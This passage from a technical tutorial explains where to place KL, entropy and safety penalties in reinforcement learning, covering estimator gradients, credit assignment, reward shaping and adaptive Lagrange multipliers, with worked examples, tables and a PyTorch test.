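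In this case, the average pull is slightly stronger for K3 in the loss (0.90) than for K1 in the reward (0.82). But 90 per cent of K3's pull comes from the one trip in ten that turns right, compared with 25 per cent of K1's. A small batch with only left turns gets a pull of 0.10 from K3 and 0.68 from K1. So K3 restrains new behaviour on average, but it depends heavily on samples that get rarer as the behaviour becomes more common.

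### Why K2 in the loss matches K1 in the reward

K2 gives a poor estimate of the divergence but the right gradient when used in the loss. Liu and colleagues prove this in two steps.

The target is the gradient of the true divergence, which equals the average of (K1 + 1) times the gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own samples. The 1 contributes nothing, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over those samples. This leaves the average of K1 times the gradient of the log-probability, which is exactly what a K1 reward penalty produces.

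The second step is to differentiate K2, which is half the square of K1, the log-ratio of the two policies. By the chain rule, the gradient of K2 is K1 times the gradient of K1, which is again the gradient of the log-probability. The two placements therefore agree on every sample as well as on average. Tang and Munos reach the same result for the average.

The proof assumes that the samples come from the current policy and treats a whole response as a single action. Loss code usually computes K2 separately for each token, so each token's gradient reflects only the divergence at that token and omits its effect on later tokens. A penalty in the reward can include that effect. K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward can therefore differ in a real training run, even with fresh samples.

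### What happened in training runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) is the widest comparison of placements. It trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, and rewarded correct final answers. It tried each placement with four KL weights (0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1), using only fresh samples. It then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, as off-distribution tasks, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

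Training with K1 in the loss was unstable at two of the four weights for Qwen and at three of the four for Llama. Where training stayed stable for Qwen, the results resembled those with no KL penalty, as expected if the average gradient is zero. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every weight in both models. *A Comedy of Estimators* attributes this to bias and noise. The two-token example suggests a more specific mechanism, in which the penalty is large on rare tokens and so makes them even rarer.

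K3 in the loss trained stably but did worse than K1 in the reward. For Qwen at a weight of 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6.21 per cent higher on mathematics and 19.06 per cent higher on the science questions. For Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics, at 15.94 per cent, compared with 3.65 per cent on science. These are relative improvements, not percentage points. Because the two models differ in this way, it is hard to claim that a correct gradient helps mainly with unfamiliar tasks.

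A further run tested the explanation that K3 in the loss lacks part of the gradient. It trained Qwen at a weight of 0.1 with K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies the complete gradient. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone. K1 in the reward was best on mathematics, and K3 in both places was best on the science questions. K3 improved when only the missing part was added, which is good evidence that the gradient matters.

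It is less clear how much of the main gap comes from the right gradient and how much from a difference in penalty strength. Higher weights lowered the scores under both placements, so whichever placement restrains the model less at a given weight has an advantage. A fairer comparison would match the runs by how far each model had moved from its reference.

Tang and Munos made that comparison by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH problems and plotting reward against KL divergence. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient followed similar curves, probably because the model stayed so close to its reference that the usual and swapped divergences were nearly equal. In their other experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, and the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while K3 in the loss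 made little progress.

The results of Liu and colleagues complicate the picture further. They trained two Qwen mathematics models with a KL weight of 0.5 and compared the three estimates in the loss. K2 kept the models closer to the reference than K3 and made training steadier, but it didn't improve the scores:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training method | Average on mathematics | Average on general reasoning |
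|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| K1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| K2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| K3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

Training with K1 in the loss worked about as well as training with no penalty, as theory predicts. But the K1 model suddenly drifted further from its reference model during training than the model with no penalty did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the added noise. K2 scored slightly below K3, although K2 has the correct gradient. Evidently, a penalty weight of 0.5 was too strong for this task, and K2 scored lower because it applied that weight more accurately.

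So the correct gradient gives β its intended meaning but doesn't always produce the highest score. These experiments all measure reasoning or divergence, not unsafe outputs. They support avoiding K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward, since both failed for reasons the mathematics explains, but they don't establish which of the stable placements produces a safer model.

### When the samples come from an older policy

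When PPO or GRPO reuses a batch, the samples no longer come from the current policy after the first update, so averages over the batch are wrong. The standard correction is to multiply by an *importance weight*, the ratio of current to old probability that PPO clips. Both algorithms apply this weight to the reward. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GRPO leaves it out of the KL term and proposed multiplying K3 by it.

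The two-token example shows the size of the error. Suppose the samples come from an older policy with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, while the current policy's are still 0.8 and 0.2. The correct gradient remains 0.222.

| Estimate in the loss | No weight | Weight treated as a plain number | Weight differentiated too |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.200 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.350 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| K3 | 0.525 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

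Treating the weight as a constant corrects only for the older samples, so each estimate returns to the value it has with fresh samples. Differentiating the weight also adds the missing sampling part, because the derivative of the weight equals the weight times the gradient of the log-probability, and the product rule therefore adds K3 times that gradient. The correction of Zhang and colleagues thus fixes both problems with K3. It also works with fresh samples, where the weight equals 1 but still has a derivative, so deleting the weight from the code removes the correction.

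K2 needs the opposite treatment. It already has the right gradient, so differentiating the weight adds an unwanted part.

The −0.200 for unweighted K1 may explain another result in *A Comedy of Estimators*. With four updates per batch and K1 in the loss, Qwen's training collapsed at every penalty weight. K1's gradient averages to zero on fresh samples, but on older ones it pushes the current policy away from the policy that generated the batch. The push grows with the distance between the two policies, so it gets stronger with each update.

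A K1 penalty in the reward avoids the omission because it is already part of the advantage when PPO applies the importance weight and clipping. In a test with much older samples and a KL weight of 0.005, *A Comedy of Estimators* found that K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised training that was unstable without a KL penalty. Training remained unstable with the other two combinations.

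Zhang and colleagues built their correction into a family of algorithms called RPG (regularised policy gradient). With the usual KL direction, RPG scored at best 52 per cent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. RPG also changed the clipping and regularly updated the reference policy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the KL correction.

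### How recent recipes treat the term

DeepSeek has used both versions. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts K3 in the loss without an importance weight, following *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy to the old one, as Zhang and colleagues suggested.

The reason it gives is that the factor $1 - r$ can be far too large in magnitude for tokens that the current policy has made very unlikely. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.001, the factor is −499 instead of the correct −6.2, and that single token can dominate an update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that these noisy updates accumulate, lower the quality of the samples and destabilise training.

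Its description of the corrected estimate as "unbiased" applies to one token at a time. The old policy also generated the preceding text, so a full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens so far. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this product is very noisy, so practical algorithms use the ratio for a single token and accept some bias in return for steadier updates.

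Other projects chose K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) trains models that refine a whole text over several passes, and it computes one log-ratio for the entire response. K3 contains the exponential of this log-ratio. If the reference's log-probability is higher by 20, K3 is about 485 million, while K2 is 200. K2 was the most robust of the three estimates in a comparison on Sudoku puzzles. Liu and colleagues report that ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, also uses K2 in the loss and periodically resets the reference policy.

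Many recipes weaken the penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* found that different subjects needed different penalty strengths, and that mathematics could improve with a weak KL penalty or none. DAPO has no KL penalty, and the training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss term. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools while reasoning, includes the K3 formula but lists its weight as 0.0. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which covers detecting fake faces, still subtracts a weighted KL term in its training objective.

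A penalty that appears in a paper's formula may therefore not have been active. The reasons for removing the penalty come mostly from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, so they are of little help to a designer whose reward comes from a learned model of human preferences.

### Checking an implementation

An implementer should first check which KL estimator the code uses and whether it is applied in the reward or the loss, because names such as "KL penalty" don't specify either and libraries often offer several combinations. *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put K1 in the reward. In VeRL, they are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. In OpenRLHF, the user selects `k1` as the estimator and leaves `use_kl_loss` unset. In SkyRL, the user sets `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and selects `k1` as the estimator type.

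In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the command `.detach()` stops gradients from flowing through a quantity, making it a constant during training. A reward penalty needs this command, but a loss term must not apply it to the policy's log-probability. The reference policy's probabilities should not carry a gradient in either placement.

If the code makes more than one update per batch, the KL term also needs an importance weight. The gradient must pass through that weight if the loss uses K1 or K3, but the code must detach the weight if the loss uses K2.

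The training logs won't reveal most of these mistakes, because K1 and K3 report the right average divergence even when their gradients are wrong. A test on the two-token example will. The version below weights each token by its exact probability instead of sampling, so the result contains no noise:

```python
import math, torch

def penalty_gradient(term, old):
    logits = torch.tensor([math.log(4.0), 0.0], requires_grad=True)
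    logp = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=0)       # policy: 0.8, 0.2
    logref = torch.log(torch.tensor([0.5, 0.5]))  # reference
    old = torch.tensor(old)                       # source of the samples
    (old * term(logp, logref, old.log())).sum().backward()
    return logits.grad[0].item()

def weighted_k3(logp, logref, logold):
    log_r = logref - logp
    weight = torch.exp(logp - logold)
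    return weight * (torch.exp(log_r) - 1 - log_r)

print(penalty_gradient(weighted_k3, [0.8, 0.2]))  # 0.222
print(penalty_gradient(weighted_k3, [0.6, 0.4]))  # 0.222
```

The implementer replaces `weighted_k3` with the KL term from the real training code, setting β to 1 and turning clipping off. To test a reward penalty, the implementer should make the function return the detached penalty times the importance weight, keeping the weight differentiable. Both calls should print 0.222.

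You can usually identify the mistake from the wrong number. With fresh samples, a result of 0 suggests K1 in the loss, 0.300 suggests K3 without a differentiable weight, −0.078 suggests K3 in the reward, and 0.172 suggests K2 with a weight that should have been detached. If only the second call fails, the importance weight is probably missing. The test covers one token, so it can't show whether a penalty on a later token reaches the earlier choices that led to it.

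## Subtracting the penalty from the reward

An unsafe outcome often follows from a decision many steps earlier. A robot that has entered a crowded ward may have no safe move left, so the useful correction is to take another route next time. Researchers call the problem of tracing an outcome back to the decisions behind it *credit assignment*. Reinforcement learning does this tracing for a penalty in the reward, but not for the usual kind of penalty in the loss.

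### Two routes

Suppose the hospital robot can take route A, which has a reward of 10, or route B, which has a reward of 5. Route A leads through a ward full of patients, where the robot can pass on the left or on the right, and either move has a weighted penalty of 8. Route B has no penalty.

With a reward penalty, route A returns 10 − 8 = 2 and route B returns 5. If the robot initially chooses each route half the time, the expected return is 3.5, so the advantages are −1.5 for A and +1.5 for B. Training therefore teaches the robot to choose route B.

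Suppose the designer instead uses a loss term equal to 8 times the probability of a penalised move in each situation the robot visits. At the junction, neither turn is a penalised move, so the term is zero. In the ward, the probabilities of the two penalised moves add up to one, so the term is 8 whatever the parameters are, and its gradient is zero. The advantages at the junction depend only on the task reward, which is 10 for A and 5 for B. The robot learns to take A and incurs the penalty on every trip.

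The average penalty depends on the junction, since it is 8p if the robot takes A with probability p. In the one-parameter policy used earlier, p rises by 0.25 per unit of θ when p = 0.5. The task reward contributes a push of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 towards A, and the full gradient of the penalty would contribute 0.25 × 8 = 2 towards B. The total is −0.75, the same push that the reward penalty gives. The loss term leaves out the push of 2, which is the sampling part of the gradient, applied here to situations instead of tokens.

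A loss term can still affect the choice at the junction indirectly. Suppose the robot could also wait until the ward empties, which avoids the penalty but cuts the reward for route A to 3. In the ward, passing is now worth 10 − 8 = 2 and waiting is worth 3, so the loss term teaches the robot to wait. Route A then yields only 3, and the robot switches to B. The two placements therefore rank the routes differently only when the policy keeps incurring the penalty after the junction. If the policy can avoid the penalty where it applies, doing so lowers the task reward, and ordinary training carries that reduction back to the junction.

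### How far back the penalty reaches

Most algorithms shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With a reward penalty β times the cost c, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\,(r_k - \beta c_k)\Big]$$

The inner sum runs from the current step to the end of the episode, so a penalty at step 100 also lowers the score of earlier actions that had nothing to do with the harm. Training has to average over many episodes, or rely on a good critic, to identify which actions caused the harm.

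The discount factor also limits how late a penalty can arrive and still change the robot's choice. If both routes give their rewards immediately but the penalty of 8 on route A arrives k steps later, the robot prefers B only if 8γᵏ is greater than 5. With γ = 0.99 this holds for delays of up to 46 steps, and with γ = 0.999 for up to 469. A designer worried about delayed harm should therefore check the discount factor before raising β.

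The discount factor also affects task rewards. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) used sparse rewards to train a simulated robot to navigate mazes. Their method's average score was 21.0 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 75.3 with 0.999.

### Paying a policy to keep going

A term added to the reward at every step also changes the policy's incentive to prolong or shorten an episode. The most detailed experiments on this side effect concern entropy, which many algorithms encourage so that the policy keeps trying different actions. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, adds entropy both to the policy's objective at the current step and to the reward from which the critic learns.

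Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call these the *entropy cost* and the *entropy reward*. The entropy cost makes the policy more random in the current situation without favouring actions that lead to any particular place. The entropy reward favours actions that lead to situations where the policy can be random.

The simplest test is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and can move one position left or right. Each step subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the episode ends only when the agent reaches the right end. The action is a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move the agent right. A policy that picks numbers evenly from this range has an entropy of about 0.7, and the weight on entropy is 0.2, so each step earns a bonus of about 0.14. With the 0.05 subtracted, the agent gains about 0.09 per step by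 not finishing.

The bonus stops when the episode ends, so the gain grows with the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain of 0.09 per step adds up to 9 if it continues forever. A limit of 50 steps does not remove the incentive to prolong the episode, because training code usually treats the limit as an interruption and still counts the value of the steps that would have followed. Yu and colleagues call this effect *reward inflation*. With the entropy weight fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress on the chain, while its critic's estimates of future reward kept rising. When SAC adjusted the weight automatically, as it normally does, it eventually solved the task but needed more training.

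The researchers tested two remedies:

- **SACLite** removes the entropy reward and keeps the entropy cost.
- **SACZero** keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that a typical step earns no bonus.

Both solved the chain. SACZero's success is good evidence for the explanation, because SACZero removes the average bonus but keeps the differences between situations.

The same problem appeared in a two-legged walking task, in which a robot receives a reward of up to 300 for covering the course and a penalty of 100 for falling. After about a million training steps, one SAC robot began doing the splits, which kept it upright in one place until the time limit. The entropy reward was positive at first and faded at about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still performing poorly at 2 million. Reducing a badly chosen bonus later in training may not undo its effects quickly.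 On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero did worse than SACLite, so the remaining differences in the entropy reward also hurt performance somewhat.

A constant bonus should not matter if episodes never end, and all three methods did equally well on an endless version of the chain. But SAC did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks with no natural end. Yu and colleagues suggest that the average bonus keeps changing as SAC adjusts the bonus's weight, so the critic has to learn a target that keeps changing too. The three methods performed similarly on four standard locomotion tasks, which suggests that the damage depends heavily on the task.

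One experiment tested a safety limit in six simulated navigation tasks. The robot was allowed to break a safety rule at most once every 2,000 steps on average, with an adaptive multiplier to enforce the limit. SACLite and SACZero met the limit by the end of training, but SAC still exceeded it on the two tasks that involved pushing an object. The bonus in SAC's reward was unrelated to safety but made the limit harder to meet, probably because the critic had to track two changing weights at once.

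### When stopping becomes the best choice

A safety penalty has the opposite sign, so it can reward a policy for ending the episode. Suppose a policy has k steps left, earns r per step and R at the end, and incurs a penalty of q per step. Ending the episode immediately costs F. Ignoring the discount, continuing is worth k(r − q) + R and stopping is worth −F, so stopping is the better choice when

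$$q > r + \frac{R + F}{k}$$

The robot's dry route takes six minutes, with a reward of −1 per minute and 10 for the delivery. Suppose the hospital adds a penalty for each minute near people, and the robot can end the episode by staying at its dock for a return of 0. If the whole route is near people, staying at the dock gives the higher return once the penalty exceeds −1 + 10/6 = 0.67 per minute. With a penalty of 1 per minute, a delivery returns −2, so the robot stays at the dock.

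That may be what the hospital wants, if a minute near people does as much harm as the penalty implies. The result is worse if an accident can end the episode. Suppose the robot has no dock, and tipping over ends the episode with a penalty of 1. Tipping over at the start gives a return of −1 and delivering gives −2, so the robot learns to tip over to avoid the safety penalty. To prevent this, the penalty for tipping over must exceed 2. In general, the penalty for an unsafe ending must exceed the largest loss that the policy could avoid by causing one.

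Yu and colleagues note that an entropy reward can cause the same problem. For continuous actions, entropy is negative if the range is narrow, for example about −0.69 for a range of width 0.5. The entropy reward then becomes a penalty on every step, so the agent tends to finish too early.

These remedies can cause problems when the signal is a safety penalty. Moving the penalty into the loss, as SACLite does with entropy, removes the incentive to stop but also removes the correction at the junction. Subtracting the average, as SACZero does, can create an incentive to wait. If the average penalty is 0.5 per minute, the robot earns +0.5 for each minute in an empty corridor, so it gains by waiting there if the task deducts less than 0.5 per minute for time. Dividing the total penalty by the length of the episode has a similar flaw, because harmless extra steps dilute the penalty.

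It is usually safer to penalize events, such as a collision or a wet crossing, than to penalize every time step. Some risks grow with exposure, though, and for those the penalty has to be per step. In either case, the training log should include how long episodes lasted and how they ended, because the total penalty can fall either when steps become safer or when there are fewer of them.

A KL penalty on every token can discourage long answers, as *DeepSeek-R1* argued, because a language model ends the episode by finishing its response. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, analyse this per-token penalty for models that write a solution, check it and then either stop or try again. If a response contains three attempts of 300 tokens each, the penalty has 900 terms for writing and only three for the decisions to stop or retry. They conclude that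 the penalty strongly constrains the writing but leaves the decisions relatively free.

The count is right for the immediate penalties, but the return for each decision also includes the penalties on later tokens. Suppose the log-probability gap averages 0.01 per token and the KL weight is 0.05. Another attempt of 300 tokens then adds a penalty of 0.15. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, retrying increases the expected return only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. A KL penalty in the reward can thus discourage a model from checking its work, even though the decision to retry takes only a few tokens.

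### The same penalty in the policy's loss and in the critic

*Offline reinforcement learning* allows a more direct comparison of penalty placements. The policy learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and cannot try new ones. The critic's estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data, so many methods penalise the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework called BRAC to compare two ways of doing this. Let $D(s)$ be the policy's divergence from the recorded behaviour in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the critic's estimate of the return after action $a$. The policy maximises $Q(s,a) - \alpha D(s)$, and the critic learns to match the target

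$$y = r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha_Q D(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. With *policy regularisation*, $\alpha_Q$ is zero, so the penalty acts as a loss term. With a *value penalty*, $\alpha_Q$ equals α, so future penalties also reduce the estimated return.

The tests used four simulated robots, with five datasets for each. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases, and this held for all four measures of divergence. It was also slightly more sensitive to settings. Wu and colleagues searched over five penalty strengths and six learning rates for each variant, so they measured the small advantage on well-tuned systems.

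A year later, Li, Yang and Luo (2020) tried both versions in *FOCAL* on a harder problem, in which one policy has to work out from recorded data which of several related tasks it faces. On complex tasks, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight, such as 1,000,000 for a four-legged robot that had to run forwards or backwards. For a running robot with different target speeds, one experiment used a value penalty with a weight of 500 and another used policy regularisation with a weight of 50.

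The large weights produced huge negative estimates of return and exploding gradients in the critic. If the divergence averages 0.01 per step, a weight of 1,000,000 makes the penalty 10,000 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these penalties add up to about 1,000,000 in the critic's estimate, which makes a difference of 200 in the task return hard to detect. With policy regularisation on a two-legged walker, the critic's estimate settled near the true return of about 200.

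A likely reason for such weights is that raising a value penalty also raises the critic's errors. With policy regularisation, the task reward sets the critic's scale, so a larger α gives the penalty a larger share of the policy's objective. With a value penalty, the critic's estimates grow with α and their errors probably do too, so a larger weight brings less control. The divergence measure may also have contributed. Li and colleagues estimated KL divergence with an extra trained network. Wu and colleagues had found this approach more sensitive to settings, though weights of 10 or less were enough in their tests.

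Tarasov and colleagues gave the two penalties separate weights in an algorithm called ReBRAC and then removed one part at a time. The table gives average scores on three groups of simulated tasks: locomotion, mazes and control of a robotic hand.

| Version of ReBRAC | Locomotion | Mazes | Hand | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties, separate weights | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| Both penalties, same weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
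| No penalty in the critic | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No penalty in the policy's loss | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The formula for the target explains the failure in the last row. The critic's estimate for an action includes penalties from the next step onward but omits the penalty on the action itself, so without the term in the policy's loss, nothing penalises the current action. This experiment did not test a complete reward penalty, which would also penalise the current action, so it does not show that reward penalties fail without a loss term.

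In the third row, removing the penalty from the critic lowered the score by only 0.7 points overall, with the largest drop in the mazes. This fits the two-route example. A policy can almost always stay close to the recorded behaviour in its current situation, so it seldom needs to choose its route in advance to avoid a later penalty. Offline results are therefore weak evidence about harms that become unavoidable after an earlier wrong choice.

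*ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) dropped the critic's penalty because its effect had been small and it added another weight to tune. The new version averaged 74.8 on ten groups of tasks, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. It also changed the networks, the training schedule and much else, so the gain does not measure the effect of dropping the penalty. The results do show that an offline method can perform well without a penalty in the critic.

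### Smooth control of a drone

Jerky motor commands waste power and can overheat a drone. Their smoothness depends only on the policy's outputs, so software can differentiate it directly. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) argue in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that a designer should use that gradient when it exists. A reward reaches the policy only through a learned estimate of return, which can be wrong.

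Their method, CAPS, adds two terms to the loss. The temporal term penalises the difference between the policy's actions in consecutive situations, and the spatial term penalises the difference between its actions in a situation and in a slightly altered copy of it. They compared CAPS with Neuroflight, a drone controller whose designers had tried to make flight smooth by carefully engineering the reward. The table gives results from real flights and includes PID, a conventional controller, for comparison.

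| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight but followed the pilot's commands less accurately. All ten CAPS controllers were fit to fly, but most Neuroflight controllers were not, and the table shows only the best of them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of where the penalty is placed, because Mysore and colleagues also replaced Neuroflight's complicated reward, which they suspect had fitted the controller too closely to the simulator, with a much simpler one.

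*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) re-tested CAPS in simulation and found that its benefit varied. CAPS reduced roughness from 1.68 to 0.51 for a two-legged walker trained with PPO, but only from 2.29 to 2.26 for a four-legged robot trained with SAC. The paper's own method, CATS, keeps only the temporal term and raises its weight steadily from zero during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to be smooth. On the four-legged robot, CATS cut roughness to 0.56, and the average return rose from 3,656 to 4,251.

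A penalty weight that rises during training is easier to use in the loss than in the reward. The critic in CATS learns only from the task reward, so changing the weight does not change the formula for its targets. If the penalty were in the reward, each change would make the critic's earlier estimates out of date. An off-policy algorithm such as SAC would also reuse stored rewards computed with the old weight. A designer who varies a reward penalty during training should store the task reward and the cost separately and combine them at each update.

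Ahn and colleagues also note earlier reports that penalizing changes of action in the reward can make control less smooth when task rewards are sparse. A loss term suits smoothness because a controller can usually choose a gentler action immediately. But it would not teach a drone to avoid a windy gap where every workable command is abrupt, because the penalty would have to influence the earlier decision to enter the gap.

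### Why safety penalties should change the best policy

Designers also modify rewards to speed up learning, for instance by paying a robot for progress towards its goal. This practice is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. In an early experiment, a learner rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in circles, collecting the reward on each loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids such problems. The designer gives each situation a number Φ, called its *potential*, and adds to each step the reward

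$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy optimal in some environments.

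This guarantee defeats the purpose of a safety penalty. Suppose the hospital tries to discourage route A by giving the ward a potential of −8, with no discount. The robot loses 8 when it enters the ward and gets 8 back when it leaves. The total reward for route A is still 10, so it remains the best choice. The hospital wants the robot to accept a lower task reward to avoid the ward, so the robot must not get the penalty back when it leaves.

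Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that starts with the potential added to its estimates of return. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience can change.

If the reward adds 8 when the robot leaves the ward but, by mistake, subtracts nothing when it enters, the robot can gain 8 each time it goes in and out. This can be worse than fully refunding an entry penalty. A designer can check for this mistake by adding up the penalties and bonuses around any loop that returns to its starting point. If the total is positive, the policy may learn to repeat the loop.

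Potentials also explain why the bonus in the chain task was harmless without an ending. A constant bonus of b per step is a shaping reward with the same potential, −b/(1 − γ), in every situation. If the episode can end, the final situation needs a potential of zero, so the bonus on the last step would have to be b/(1 − γ) instead of b. For a safety penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty on the last step would have to be 100. This larger final penalty removes the incentive to stop early, but it also removes every other effect of the constant penalty. It makes sense only when the designer wants the agent to respond to differences between steps and not to the number of steps.

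Robotics designers often give up the guarantee that shaping rewards won't change the best policy. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robots learned from simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. A bonus meant only to speed up learning may then offset part of a safety penalty, so the designer has to compare the total reward for complete routes.

Potential-based shaping can still help a policy learn from a safety penalty that is in the reward. Suppose the hospital keeps the real penalty of 8 in the ward and gives the corridor leading to it a potential of −8. The robot loses 8 as soon as it turns into the corridor. When it enters the ward, it gets that 8 back and incurs the real penalty. Route A still returns 2 in total, but the robot now receives the negative reward at the turn, where it can still choose route B.

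## Enforcing a limit with an adaptive multiplier

An adaptive multiplier λ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. It takes only a line or two of code, but λ tends to change too late, so the cost can swing above and below the limit for much of training.

### The constrained problem and the training loop

Researchers call the underlying problem a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability of each next situation, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost $c$ for each step and a limit $d$. The task is to find the policy that solves

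$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

where $J_R$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. If there are several costs, each has its own limit and multiplier.

The discount factor γ strongly affects what a limit allows. A robot that incurs a cost of 0.05 on each of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 50, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost is only about 5. A limit of 25 would therefore forbid this behavior if applied to the total but allow it if applied to the discounted cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the limit with the undiscounted total, which is usually what a designer has in mind.

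The training loop has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Compute the average total cost per episode, $J_C$.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η($J_C$ − d)), where η is the multiplier's step size.
4. Update the policy on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, divided by 1 + λ.
5. Update the critics and return to step 1.

The documentation of SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, gives an example with concrete settings. In SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the limit is 25, the measured cost is 50, λ starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.035. With the formula in step 3, the new multiplier is

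$$\lambda = 0.001 + 0.035\times(50-25) = 0.876$$

SafePO, however, updates λ with Adam instead of plain ascent. Adam is a common optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first update, this division cancels the size of the violation, so Adam raises λ by about 0.035, to about 0.036, whether the cost is 26 or 500. If the cost stayed at 50, Adam would need about 25 updates to reach the 0.876 that plain ascent reaches in one.

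The difference matters as soon as the policy updates. Writing $A_r$ for the reward advantage and $A_c$ for the cost advantage, the two multipliers give

$$\frac{A_r-0.876A_c}{1.876}=0.533A_r-0.467A_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{A_r-0.036A_c}{1.036}=0.965A_r-0.035A_c$$

After one bad batch, plain ascent gives safety almost half the weight, while Adam gives it less than 4 per cent. Copying the step size of 0.035 into code that uses plain ascent will therefore make training very different.

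Adam also averages recent gradients, which delays its response to changes in the cost. If the cost stays at 50 for a long time and then drops to 20, plain gradient ascent lowers λ immediately, but Adam with its usual settings keeps raising λ for about 17 more updates.

A library's code may update λ differently from the formula in its guide. The guide to OmniSafe, another such library, is titled *Lagrangian Methods* and gives the plain-ascent formula, but OmniSafe's source code passes the gradient to whichever optimiser the configuration names. The configuration can also set an upper bound on λ.

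Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from inflating the update, but it also shrinks the reward term. At λ = 100, the policy trains on 0.01$A_r$ − 0.99$A_c$, so it learns almost nothing about its task until λ falls.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

Under the plain update, λ is a running total of past violations. It keeps rising as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast, and it is still high when the cost reaches the limit.

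The hospital robot, with its expected return of 4 + 4p and its limit of one wet trip in ten, gives the simplest case. If training adjusts $p$, the probability of a wet trip, directly by gradient ascent in very small steps, then

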